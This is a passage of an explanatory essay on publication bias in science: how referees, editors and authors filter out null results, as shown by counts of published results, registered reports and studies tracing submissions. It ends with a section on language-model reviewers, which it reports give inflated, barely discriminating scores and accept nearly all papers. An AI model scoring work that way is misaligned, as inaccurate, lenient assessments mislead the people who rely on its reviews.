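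A null result can also be a sign of poor execution, even to a referee with no opinion about the programme. If the teachers never delivered the lessons, the trial would find no effect, and its standard error could still look normal. Other faults make positive results more likely. A team that tries several analyses and reports the best one, for example, will tend to find an effect. Suppose an undecided referee is judging a trial with 80% power, and again gives it a 70% chance of being sound. If 90% of unsound trials produced null results, a null result should lower that chance to 60%. If only 40% did, it should raise the chance to 77%. The referee therefore needs to know which faults are common in her field before she can treat a null result as a bad sign.

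### Telling reasonable doubt from bias

Reasonable doubt depends on what people already believe, so one good test for bias is to compare people who believe the same thing but want different answers. Gerber and Green describe an experiment of this kind by Kunda (1987), who chose coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with similar opinions about whether coffee was harmful. After reading scientific evidence that it harmed women, the women who drank coffee were less convinced. Bias is the obvious explanation, but years of drinking coffee without ill effects might also have given them reason to doubt the evidence.

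In a laboratory experiment, Koehler gave graduate students opinions about fictitious scientific issues, then had them rate research on those issues. They favoured research that agreed with their opinions, even though they presumably had little reason to want one answer over another. The preference grew with the strength of the belief, as it should on the Bayesian account. In the songbird example, the gap in estimated soundness is about 0.08 for a referee who is 60% sure and 0.41 for one who is 90% sure. Jern and colleagues count Koehler's work among the studies in which people's reasoning appears consistent with normative principles. Koehler also found a stronger effect on general judgements than on specific ones. This fits the Bayesian account too, because a result is evidence about hidden faults but not about the randomisation procedure described in the paper. These patterns can't show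 whether the students discounted disagreeing research by the right amount.

Other findings are much harder to defend. The economists in Chopra and colleagues' study penalised null results more when they saw p-values, and null results received low ratings for precision in the follow-up experiment. Chopra and colleagues argue that inferences about hidden quality can't explain these ratings, since the precision was shown.

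Schuette and Fazio (1995), whom Gerber and Green also describe, found that attitudes to the death penalty strongly predicted how people rated research on it, except among those who expected the experimenters to compare their ratings with an expert panel's. If the doubts had been reasonable, people would have had no need to drop them because someone was checking. (They may just have tried to guess what the panel would say.)

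In Gerber and Green's basic model, people who start on opposite sides draw closer as they read the same evidence. Gerber and Green found that Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77 between the yearly changes, and they saw little sign of bias in this. *Beyond the Running Tally* (Bartels, 2002) defended the older view that party loyalty distorts perception. Moving in parallel is a weaker test than converging, because two groups can respond equally to each new event and still never settle their disagreement. The same would apply to rival schools of scientists who have read each other's papers for decades.

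Referees who see no results provide another check. The songbird referee expects an agreeing result about three times in four, and her estimates after the two results, weighted by how likely each is, average to her starting estimate: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. A rational referee can't expect both possible results to lower her estimate. In Mahoney's experiment, the average recommendation was 3.4 without results, 3.2 with supportive results and 1.8 with contrary ones, and no weighted average of 3.2 and 1.8 gives 3.4. But a recommendation covers more than soundness, and the difference between 3.4 and 3.2 could easily be chance. His methodology ratings pass the test, because the average without results, 3.4, lies between 2.4 for contrary results and 4.2 for supportive ones.

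The most informative design would measure every input to Bayes' rule. Hill, in *Learning Together Slowly*, did this for political facts and found that people updated their beliefs about 73% as far as the rule required, with a modest bias towards what they already believed. Before and after showing referees the results, an experimenter could ask them how likely they think the hypothesis is, how sound the study looks, and how often a study like it would give a misleading result.

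A gap in ratings alone doesn't show that a referee judged unfairly. If a referee who was 90% sure of behaviourism had turned her estimates of soundness directly into marks on Mahoney's scale from 0 to 6, she would have given the contrary paper about 2.4 and the supportive one about 4.8. That gap of 2.4 points is larger than the 1.8 points Mahoney found. Emerson's referees have less of an excuse, because surgeons still disagreed about the extra day of antibiotics and few could have had good grounds for being 90% sure of either answer.

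## How often published papers report positive results, and what registered reports change

Experiments with invented papers show how individual referees react to a result. Counts of published results show how one-sided the literature is, but not who made it that way.

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, searched 10,837 journals for papers whose authors wrote that they were testing a hypothesis, and sampled them at random within each large discipline. Of the 2,434 papers he analysed, 84% reported a positive result. He counted a result as positive if it supported the hypothesis, whether or not the authors used a significance test.

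### Counts by discipline and over time

Fanelli read each abstract, and the full text when he needed it, and judged whether the authors had concluded that the evidence supported their hypothesis. He counted partial support as positive. When a paper tested several hypotheses, he used only the first. An untrained assistant with brief written instructions classified 18 out of 20 papers the same way he did.

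These rules can raise or lower the figure. A hypothesis tested on several outcomes has several chances of partial support, which raises the share of positive results. But the 151 papers with more than one hypothesis had negative results more often, and Fanelli suspects that some authors proposed a first hypothesis in order to reject it in favour of a later one. He would have counted such a paper as negative even though it supported the later hypothesis.

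The share of positive results ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Fanelli took the ranking as support for the old idea of a hierarchy of sciences, in which researchers in "softer" fields have more freedom to find what they expect. The ranking fit that idea only loosely, since physics and chemistry both had higher shares than general social science, and applied disciplines had high shares whatever their subject.

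He also discussed other explanations. Physicists and chemists usually have precise data, so statistical power alone should give them more positive results than psychologists, yet they report fewer. Psychologists may test safer hypotheses, perhaps after informal observation has partly convinced them. Fields may also use the phrase "testing the hypothesis" differently, with astronomers using it mostly when they are about to reject one. So a field's place in the ranking is a poor measure of how biased its researchers are, let alone its referees.

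Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, extended the count to over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. He reported that the share of positive results had grown by over 22% in relative terms, from 70% to 86%.

De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, point out that Fanelli knew each paper's discipline when he classified it. He also coded the papers from 2000 to 2007 first and the older ones later. If he became stricter over time about what counted as support, the older papers would look less positive and the data would show a rise that never happened. This concern has some force because year of publication had made no significant difference in his 2010 sample, so the evidence for a rise seems to depend largely on the papers he coded last.

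De Winter and Dodou also doubt the differences between fields. In the later data, the average share was 78.3% in the physical sciences, 80.1% in the biological sciences and 81.5% in the social sciences, differences too small to suggest a hierarchy. They add that the confidence intervals for the yearly increases overlap, at 0.99 to 1.90 points in the social sciences and 0.19 to 1.11 in the physical sciences. This overlap does not rule out a difference, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. Here the difference is 0.79 points a year with a standard error of about 0.33, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.

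In their own searches of abstracts from 1990 to 2013, the apparent trend in null results depended on which expressions they counted. P-values from 0.041 to 0.049 became about 10 times as common, while those from 0.051 to 0.059 became less than 4 times as common, which suggests a growing excess of results that just reach significance. But "p > 0.05" became 4.8 times as common, while "p < 0.05" became only 1.4 times as common.

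### What political scientists put in their abstracts

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, made a much larger count within a single discipline. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. Among the 39,820 articles that used statistical methods, 94% of abstracts reported at least one non-null finding, 18% reported at least one null finding, and 1.7% reported only null findings.

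Fanelli classified papers by whether their first hypothesis was supported, whereas these figures depend on which findings the abstract mentions. Suppose researchers predict that reminder postcards will raise turnout at an election, but find that turnout doesn't change and young voters become better informed. Fanelli would count the paper as negative. Briggs and colleagues would count it among the 94%, since its abstract mentions a non-null finding. If the researchers left turnout out of the abstract, the paper would also join the 78% of articles that mention only non-null findings. The 94% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of political scientists' main predictions came true. Briggs and colleagues chose to study abstracts because they wanted their measure to reflect authors' decisions to play down null results.

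They checked the language model, GPT-5 mini, against a set of reference answers. To produce these, they compared two graduate students' answers with those of a larger model, GPT-5, and resolved the disagreements themselves without knowing whose answer was whose. GPT-5 mini missed fewer features of the articles than the students did. The check would overlook any error that the students and GPT-5 all made, but there would have to be a great many such errors to account for a figure as unusual as 1.7%.

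The share of abstracts with only null findings barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024, although many more authors were sharing their data and code by then. The share was 2.3% in the discipline's three top journals and highest at the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, at 13%. Only 0.42% of abstracts ruled out an effect large enough to matter, which is the most informative kind of null result.

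Some fields report mostly positive results without relying on significance tests. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to have beaten standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on a comparison with a weak competitor. Such claims may well be true, but they are much easier to support than they sound, so a high share of positive results can come from easy tests as well as from unpublished failures.

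### How many positive results there should be

A share of 84% or 94% is suspicious only if honest, complete reporting would produce a lower one. If each study tests one hypothesis with a significance threshold of 0.05, the expected share is:

positive share = (proportion of hypotheses that are true × power) + (proportion that are false × 0.05)

Take 100 hypotheses, half of them true, and studies with 80% power. The 50 true hypotheses yield 40 significant results and the 50 false ones yield 2.5 by chance, for a total of 42.5%. Other assumptions give these shares:

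| Hypotheses that are true | Power 25% | Power 50% | Power 80% | Power 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| 50% | 15% | 28% | 43% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

If researchers tested only true hypotheses with the conventional 80% power, they would get positive results only 80% of the time. Psychology's rate of positive results is 91.5%, which would require more than 91% power even if every hypothesis were true. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that this very high rate is at odds with the field's notoriously low statistical power.

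The formula fits Fanelli's counts imperfectly because he counted partial support as positive. If researchers test a true hypothesis on two independent outcomes with 80% power for each, at least one will be significant 96% of the time. Fanelli's 84% could therefore come from a field with good power, mostly true hypotheses and generous definitions of support, though such a field would be unusual. The formula also needs a smaller correction for directional hypotheses, where the false-positive rate is closer to 0.025 than 0.05 because half of chance findings will point the opposite way from the prediction.

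Briggs and colleagues allow for studies that run more than one test. They take statistical power in political science to be 25%, an average from earlier research, and assume that three quarters of the tested hypotheses are true, which they call generous. On those figures, 80% of tests should give null results. If each study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies should find nothing significant (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Yet only about 2% of published abstracts report only null results.

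To reconcile the two, Briggs and colleagues estimate that a study with five null results has about a 3.8% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. They assume that a study with at least one significant result is always published, which makes it about 26 times as likely to appear. If each study ran only one test, that figure would be roughly 200. The exact ratio depends on guesses about statistical power and about how many tests matter to a paper, but they found strong selection for significant results under every reasonable combination they tried.

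### The two stages of a registered report

In a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

At the first stage, researchers submit their introduction, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect data. Referees consider whether the question is interesting, whether the design can answer it and whether the sample is large enough, and can ask for changes before the study begins. If the editor is satisfied, the journal accepts the paper in principle. The researchers then run the study as agreed and add the results and discussion. At the second stage, referees check that the researchers kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. The journal cannot reject the paper for having a null result. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them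 as exploratory.

Referees at the first stage are in much the same position as the group in Mahoney's experiment who read only an introduction and methods. They can't prefer a significant result, because there are no results yet, but they can still favour a hypothesis they believe in or a question that suits their politics.

Results-blind review of a finished study also hides the result from referees, but the authors know it and might submit a null result because they expect trouble publishing it elsewhere. The organisers' *Special Issue Introduction* to the GLES Open Science Challenge 2021, a trial of registered reports in political science, explains that this was impossible in the trial because neither authors nor referees knew the outcome at the first stage.

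Preregistration is a weaker safeguard than a registered report. Researchers publish their hypotheses, and ideally their analysis plan, in advance, but the journal still decides whether to publish the article after seeing the results. Among the preregistered articles Briggs and colleagues counted, 39% mentioned a null finding in the abstract, compared with 18% of all statistical articles, and 6.3% mentioned only null findings, compared with 1.7%. Even so, 93% of the preregistered articles highlighted a non-null finding.

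### From 96% to 44%

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. Like Fanelli, they looked at the first hypothesis in each. Authors reported support for that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

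Applying the formula to the 44% gives a rough estimate of how often the hypotheses were true. At 80% power, the estimate is (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 52%. With only 71 papers, the 95% interval around the 44% runs from about 33% to 55%, so the estimate could be anywhere from 37% to 67%. The estimate also depends on power. It would be 43% at 95% power, which *Nature Human Behaviour* requires of registered reports that use conventional significance tests, and 87% at 50% power.

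The same calculation for the ordinary articles puts the share of true hypotheses at 121%, which is impossible. Even with 95% power, the share would have to be slightly more than 100%.

Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted hypotheses instead of papers. The data supported 39.5% of the 296 hypotheses in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine. This is close to the 44%, but the two samples must overlap a good deal, so it is only partly a separate confirmation. Hypotheses from the same paper also tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger than Allen and Mehler's interval of about 34% to 45%.

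Allen and Mehler found that 60.5% of hypotheses were unsupported, and compared this with estimates that only 5% to 20% of findings in the wider literature are null. According to their *Correction* (2019), those estimates come from Fanelli's count over time and a survey of p-values in leading science journals. A p-value in a table may not belong to a hypothesis stated in advance, so this comparison is looser than the one Scheel and colleagues made. Allen and Mehler call their comparison exploratory.

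### Whether the two kinds of paper are comparable

Researchers were not randomly assigned to write registered reports or ordinary articles, so the 52-point gap may reflect differences in the research as well as in the format.

Many registered reports are replications, and researchers often choose to repeat findings that they doubt, which could lower the share of positive results. In Allen and Mehler's figures, the data supported 34.0% of the hypotheses in replications and 45.5% in original research. Replications do lower the average, but original registered reports are still about 50 percentage points below ordinary articles. The rate was also low in a replication project outside the format, described in the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*. Researchers repeated 100 psychology studies from 2008, of which 97 had reported significant results. If the original effects had been as large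 as reported, about 89 of the 97 should have been significant again, but only 35 were.

Authors may also save their riskier ideas for registered reports, because a promise of publication matters more to someone who thinks a hypothesis has a one in three chance of being right than to someone who is nearly sure. This could explain much of the 44% rate in registered reports. It can't explain the 96% rate in ordinary articles, since studies with 80% power would get positive results only about 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. Differences in power probably don't explain the gap either, since journals tend to demand large samples for registered reports, which should produce more positive results.

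Authors also chose whether to use registered reports. The first psychologists to use them were probably more worried about publication bias than their colleagues, and some would have reported a null result plainly in any journal. They also needed enough time. Allen and Mehler say from experience that the requirements of preregistration and registered reports can easily double the length of a project, which is hard on researchers with short contracts. If a journal required registered reports from everyone, authors who cared less about null results might look for ways around the rules, and the share of positive results might be higher than 44%. Briggs and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who choose to preregister may differ from others in ways that also make them more willing to report null results.

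These objections make 44% an unreliable estimate of what psychologists would find if they published everything. They do much less to make 96% believable.

### What the counts say about referees

Suppose 44% of the studies behind ordinary articles had positive results, as in registered reports. For 96% of published articles to be positive, a positive result would have to be about 31 times as likely as a negative one to be published. The ratio would be smaller if authors had turned some negative results into positive ones through selective reporting.

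Experimenters have measured much smaller preferences than that in referees. If editors followed the recommendation of a single referee like those in Emerson's experiment, and 44% of submissions had positive results, 49% of published papers would have them. At the harsher of Emerson's two journals, the share would reach about 60% if the editor required two favourable reports.

But authors may submit only studies that worked. Referees could then be impartial, or have a strong preference for positive results that rarely matters because they see so few null results, or have a reputation for that preference which discourages authors from submitting null results. The share of published papers reporting positive results would look the same in each case.

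Registered reports don't show how much referees contribute to the high rate of positive results, because the format changes several things at once. Referees can't react to the result, authors lose their main reason to abandon a disappointing study, and a plan agreed in advance leaves less room to search the data for something significant. The drop in positive results from 96% to 44% combines all of these effects with any differences between the studies themselves. Measuring the referees' effect would require knowing what authors submitted and what happened to each submission.

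## Whether referees, editors or authors filter out null results

A null result can be dropped at four points before publication. Researchers may never write it up, or may write it up but never submit it. If they do submit it, an editor may reject it without consulting referees (a desk rejection) or after reading their reports. Referees directly influence only the last of these decisions.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

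Abandoned studies are hard to count because they usually leave no public record. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, solved this by using the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. TESS sends proposals to referees before any data are collected and requires enough statistical power, so its null results don't come simply from small samples. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. When they found no paper, they emailed the researchers to ask what had happened.

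They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most of them failed, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

About 62% of the strong results were published, compared with 21% of the null ones. Most of this gap arose before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. If they had written up null results as often as strong ones, and the share of written-up null results that were published had stayed the same, about 56% of the null results would have been published.

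That figure is probably too high, since researchers presumably wrote up their more promising null results. The data are also weak evidence of what journals did. Among the papers that researchers wrote, 64% of those with strong results and 59% of those with null results were published, which is not a significant difference. But only 17 of the written papers had null results, so the true difference could be anything from about 31 points in favour of strong results to 20 points in favour of null ones. The table also doesn't separate unpublished papers that journals rejected from those that nobody submitted.

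Franco and colleagues classified results by how researchers described their own findings. For unwritten studies, those descriptions came from emails or the TESS website. Someone writing a paper has a reason to look for a positive finding to include, so the same data might have counted as mixed in a paper and null in an email. This would exaggerate the gap, but the main finding held even when Franco and colleagues allowed for unrealistically high amounts of misclassification.

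In 26 cases, researchers who had not written up a null result explained why in some detail. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves, and nine had given other projects priority. The other two had published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

### Following medical studies from the start

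Medical researchers began tracing studies in this way much earlier. In a study published in 1992, Kay Dickersin and her colleagues followed up applications to two American ethics boards, and other groups did the same with other boards and funders. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* (Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2009) combined this work with studies that began following research later, when it was presented at a conference or submitted to a journal. It compared the odds of publication (the number of published studies divided by the number of unpublished ones) for positive and non-positive results.

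| Where the count began | Groups of studies | Odds ratio in favour of positive results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or funding | 12 | 2.78 | 2.10 to 3.69 |
| Submission to a drug regulator | 4 | 5.00 | 2.01 to 12.45 |
| Conference abstract | 27 | 1.70 | 1.44 to 2.02 |
| Submission to a journal | 4 | 1.06 | 0.80 to 1.39 |

If half of all non-positive studies reach print, an odds ratio of 2.78 means that about 74% of positive ones do, while 1.06 means only about 51%. Song and colleagues concluded that publication bias arises mainly before researchers present their findings at conferences or submit them to journals. (The figure for drug regulators is the least typical, because two of the four groups consisted of antidepressant trials.)

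Stern and Simes, who also followed studies from the start, still found publication bias among studies with at least 100 participants, so small samples don't explain the whole pattern. A more serious problem is that many of these surveys asked investigators how important or striking their own results were. An investigator who never published a study may remember its result as unimportant.

Song and colleagues also mention a survey of psychological research at one university, in which researchers submitted 74% of the studies with significant results for publication and 4% of the rest. No experiment on referees has found a preference nearly that large.

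### What journals do with the papers they receive

The figure of 1.06 comes from four studies of submitted manuscripts. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson and colleagues, 2002) covered 745 trials submitted to *JAMA*. The journal accepted 20.4% of those with significant results and 15.2% of the others (p = 0.07).

*Predictors of publication* (Lee, Boyd and colleagues, 2006) followed 1,107 manuscripts submitted to the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. After adjustment for other features, the odds ratio of acceptance for manuscripts with significant results was 0.83, which slightly favours nonsignificant results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 1.96. The interval is so wide because the journals accepted only 68 manuscripts, and the published percentages imply that only about seven of those 68 reported a nonsignificant main result.

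The other two studies looked at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. Okike and colleagues found that the journal accepted 23.0% of 235 manuscripts with nonpositive findings and 21.3% of 620 with positive ones. They told surgeons to submit negative and neutral studies, confident that the direction of the findings would not affect the decision. However, Song and colleagues report that in a subgroup of 156 manuscripts with strong study designs, the journal accepted 37% of the positive papers, 36% of the neutral ones and 5% of the negative ones. If "neutral" means that the study found no difference, the journal penalised unwelcome results here but not null ones. But the 5% can represent only a few papers, because the negative manuscripts were only part of the 156.

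Journals have to cooperate with this kind of research, and editors who know about a study may behave better than usual. Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, reduced this problem by examining eight journals' records after editors had made their decisions. They found 472 submitted drug trials and usually counted a trial as positive if its main result was significant and supported the drug.

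Editors desk-rejected 47.0% of the positive trials and 46.5% of the negative ones. The journals published about 40% of the positive trials that went to referees and 38% of the negative ones. Editors don't seem to have favoured positive results, either alone or with referees' advice. The journals may have differed, though. *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* published 68% of its positive trials and 42% of its negative ones, while six of the eight journals published a larger share of the negative trials. Most of these differences come from a few papers each.

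### Why equal acceptance rates don't clear editors

*The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* was also one of the two journals in Emerson's experiment, and its referees showed the larger preference for the positive version. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why Okike's figures conflict with Emerson's. If the journal's acceptance rate had been lower for null papers by the same proportion as the recommendation rate among Emerson's referees, it would have accepted about 15% of them, and Okike's data make a rate that low unlikely.

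The editors may have corrected for their referees' preference or decided on other grounds, since they rejected nearly four fifths of all submissions. The two studies also made different comparisons. Emerson's referees judged two versions of the same paper, while Okike and colleagues compared the positive and null papers that surgeons chose to submit.

In *Misunderstanding publication bias*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2012) responded to Ben Goldacre's book *Bad Pharma*, which had called journals apparently blameless. Senn argues that equal acceptance rates would show that editors are impartial only if the positive and null papers they receive are equally good. They probably aren't, he argues, because authors consider their chances before they submit. If authors believe that journals are harder on null results, they will submit only their best null results. Senn thinks this difference in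 quality undermines all the studies of acceptance rates.

Suppose a journal accepts 40% of strong papers with positive results, 25% of strong papers with null results, and 10% of weak papers with positive results. If half the positive submissions are strong, the journal accepts (40 + 10) / 2 = 25% of all positive submissions. If authors with null results submit only strong papers, the journal accepts 25% of those too. The acceptance rates are identical, even though a null result reduces a strong paper's chances by 15 percentage points.

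An impartial journal would have accepted 40% of strong papers, whatever their results. With the same submissions, it would have accepted 40% of the null papers and 25% of the positive ones. So if the null papers that journals receive are better than the positive ones, equal acceptance rates are evidence of bias.

There is some evidence that negative submissions are better than positive ones. Lynch and colleagues, who also studied *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, found that the negative submissions were of higher quality (p = 0.003), but found no significant difference in acceptance by result. Seth Leopold, who later worked on Emerson's experiment, was in this group. If the people who scored quality preferred positive results, as Emerson's referees did, they would have underrated the negative papers, so the real difference may have been larger.

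Olson's data from *JAMA* are weak evidence against Senn. If null papers are better than positive ones, adjusting for quality should increase the apparent advantage of positive results. Instead, adjusting for quality and other characteristics slightly reduced the odds ratio, from about 1.43 to 1.30. The evidence is weak because a quality score misses much of what editors care about and the estimates were imprecise.

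*Biased under-reporting of research reflects biased under-submission more than biased editorial rejection* (Chalmers and Dickersin, 2013) replied that Senn had overlooked the main cause. In surveys of investigators, nearly all unpublished studies were unpublished because nobody had submitted them, usually for lack of interest in the results. The investigators rarely mentioned rejection by a journal. But Chalmers and Dickersin agreed that the acceptance rates couldn't rule out editorial bias, and that experiments had found it.

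*Authors are also reviewers* (Senn, 2013) gives five reasons to think that authors consider their chance of acceptance when deciding whether to submit. One is that doing so would be rational. If P is the probability of acceptance, R the value of a publication to the author and C the cost of submitting, an author should submit when P × R > C, or P > C/R. If she values a publication as much as twelve weeks of her time and needs one week to prepare the submission, she should submit when the chance of acceptance is above about 8%. In the example, she would submit a weak positive paper, but she would not submit a weak null one if the journal accepted only 5% of such papers.

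Two of his other reasons are that researchers submit fewer of their negative studies, so the ones they submit are unlikely to be typical, and that Lynch found the submitted negative studies to be of higher quality. He also points out that his account explains how referees can prefer positive results in experiments even though positive and negative studies are accepted at equal rates.

His main reason is that authors and referees are mostly the same people. He argues that referees can be cleared only if a researcher who thinks her own null results aren't worth submitting becomes perfectly fair when she judges someone else's. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a researcher can drop a null result to work on a more exciting project and still think that a colleague's null result deserves to be published. Writing a paper takes months of her time, while recommending someone else's takes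 very little.

### One economics journal from submission to publication

If authors choose what to submit with journals in mind, research on filtering should examine submissions as well as decisions. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined both at the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal that accepts about 6% of submissions. The study collected 20,206 test statistics from the main tables of papers submitted between 2013 and 2018, including desk-rejected papers, papers rejected after review, and the first and final drafts of accepted papers.

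Their main method, the caliper test, compares the number of results just above and just below a significance threshold. Economists often report significance at the 10% level as well as the 5% level. An estimate must be about 1.645 times its standard error to reach the 10% level and about 1.96 times to reach the 5% level. Without selection, about as many results should fall just below either threshold as just above it, with slightly more below. An excess just above the threshold suggests that somebody has been selecting results.

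The first drafts already had such an excess, so referees and editors at this journal could not have created it. New Things Under the Sun, a continually updated review of research on innovation, compares this with an earlier study of economics articles, which also found the excess in their working papers. However, many papers round their figures heavily, so a coefficient reported as 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 may be above or below the significance threshold. When Brodeur and colleagues corrected for rounding, most of their formal tests no longer detected an excess in the first drafts.

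Editors seem to have removed some of the barely significant results. Near the 10% threshold, estimates in desk-rejected papers were 14 percentage points more likely to be significant than estimates in papers sent to referees. The gap was still 12 points after adjustment for the editor, the research method and the authors' characteristics. Editors may have been suspicious of p-values just under 0.10, or papers with such values may have been weaker in other ways. There was no such gap at the 5% threshold.

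Referees, by contrast, seemed to favour significant results. Near the 5% threshold, estimates were 5 percentage points more likely to be significant in papers that received a weakly positive recommendation than in papers that a referee wanted to reject, and 8 percentage points more likely in papers that received a strongly positive one. Both differences are only marginally significant, with p-values a little under 0.10. The differences were smaller at the 10% threshold.

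The two tendencies roughly cancelled out. After adjustment, the final drafts of accepted papers were no more likely than rejected papers to have results just significant at the 5% level, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Authors' revisions also made little difference. About 59% of the rejected papers later appeared elsewhere, and those that never did had more of these just-significant results. If journals in general were rejecting papers for missing the 5% threshold, the unpublished papers should have had fewer.

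These comparisons only concern results near a threshold, so the caliper test can't show how referees treated a paper whose main estimate is a tenth of its standard error. About half the estimates in the first drafts were not significant even at the 10% level, so economists do submit null estimates. But the average paper had more than 20 estimates in its main tables, and papers with only null estimates may be much rarer.

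Referees at other journals may also have reviewed the submissions before. Authors often send a paper to a more prestigious journal first, and they may change their analysis after a referee there complains about a weak result. Referees at one journal can therefore contribute to an excess of significant results in first submissions to another. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### Authors who expect rejection

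Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed economists who had recently published in leading journals. Of the 561 they invited, 143 completed the survey. In the previous five years, 30% had stopped a study after finding null results and 27% had decided not to submit a paper for that reason. Almost half had at some point reported only some of the outcomes they examined, and 24% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results.

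On a scale from 1 to 10, the economists rated the influence of statistical significance on editors and referees at 8 on average. For each extra point in their rating, respondents were 8 percentage points more likely to have stopped a study or withheld a paper (p = 0.02). Expecting bias may lead people to abandon null results, or people who have abandoned them may blame journals afterwards.

Researchers in other fields have similar expectations. Several interviewees in *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias* thought that authors may not try to publish because they expect referees and editors to be biased. Clinical trial researchers interviewed for *The natural history of conducting and reporting clinical trials* believed that a journal's interest depends on the direction of the findings.

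Brodeur and colleagues conclude that authors are mainly responsible for filtering out null results, and that many economists falsely believe editors and referees strongly prefer significant results. That belief looks exaggerated, given how little net effect peer review had at this journal. But it has some basis, since their own data suggest that referees lean towards significance, and Emerson's experiment found a clear preference in another field.

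Even a small preference for positive results can deter authors from submitting null ones. Suppose a journal accepts 9% of weak positive papers and 7% of weak null ones. If authors submit only when the chance of acceptance is above 8%, they will submit the weak positive papers but none of the weak null ones. The journal's records will then contain no rejected weak null papers that could reveal its preference. In practice, authors have different cut-offs and only a rough idea of their chances, so some would still submit weak null papers.

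How much blame authors and referees each deserve therefore depends on why authors give up. In Franco's emails, 15 of 26 explanations were about the prospects of publication, which makes referees and editors partly responsible for papers they never saw. The medical investigators in Chalmers and Dickersin's surveys mostly said they weren't interested. But someone may lose interest in a result because she doubts that a good journal will take it, and she might not be able to tell whether the doubt or the loss of interest came first.

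Brodeur and colleagues think that telling referees to ignore statistical significance can be particularly effective. Even if it worked, it wouldn't settle whether referees, editors or authors filter out null results. A public instruction could make referees fairer and also encourage authors to submit more null results, including weaker ones. The acceptance rate for null papers might then fall even though the journal had become less biased.

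## Whether language-model reviewers share these preferences

Some referees are now language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and can write reviews and give scores. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, supplied one clearly labelled AI review for every main-track submission in 2026. Human referees also use models unofficially to write their reviews. Lee cites an analysis by Pangram Labs that flagged 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

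A language-model reviewer might favour significant results, favour results it expects, or mark down papers with critical or negative conclusions. It might also give every paper a high score, which isn't a preference for any kind of result. Researchers have measured this general leniency far more often than the other three tendencies.

### High scores for almost everything

Fichtl and colleagues had three models review the same versions of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions that the human referees had seen. The human referees gave an average score of 4.3 out of 10, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9.

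| Reviewer | Average score, accepted papers | Average score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Llama 4 | 8.00 | 8.03 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 |

GPT-5 scored the papers too generously, but it ranked them somewhat as people did (a correlation of 0.62). The other two models' scores were almost unrelated to the human scores.

Leniency also varies between models. In *All Accept No Reject* (2026), six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about two thirds of them, close to the human rate, while the other four accepted more than 98%. Even GPT-5 and o3 were very poor at picking the papers that people had accepted.

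A model that adds three points to every paper treats positive and null results alike. If a research system used its scores to choose the best of several drafts, the extra points would not change the choice. But leniency can hide a preference. Llama 4's scores for the accepted papers had a standard deviation of only 0.32. If it scored the null version of a paper 0.2 points lower, the gap would look trivial on a ten-point scale but would be more than half a standard deviation. An experimenter who recorded only whether each version scored above 6 would miss the gap.

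Average scores can't reveal such a preference either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two rules for referees at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. One rule banned language models, and the other let referees use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Models could have made referees kinder to papers with positive results and harsher to those with null results without changing these averages.

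### One pair of abstracts from 2023

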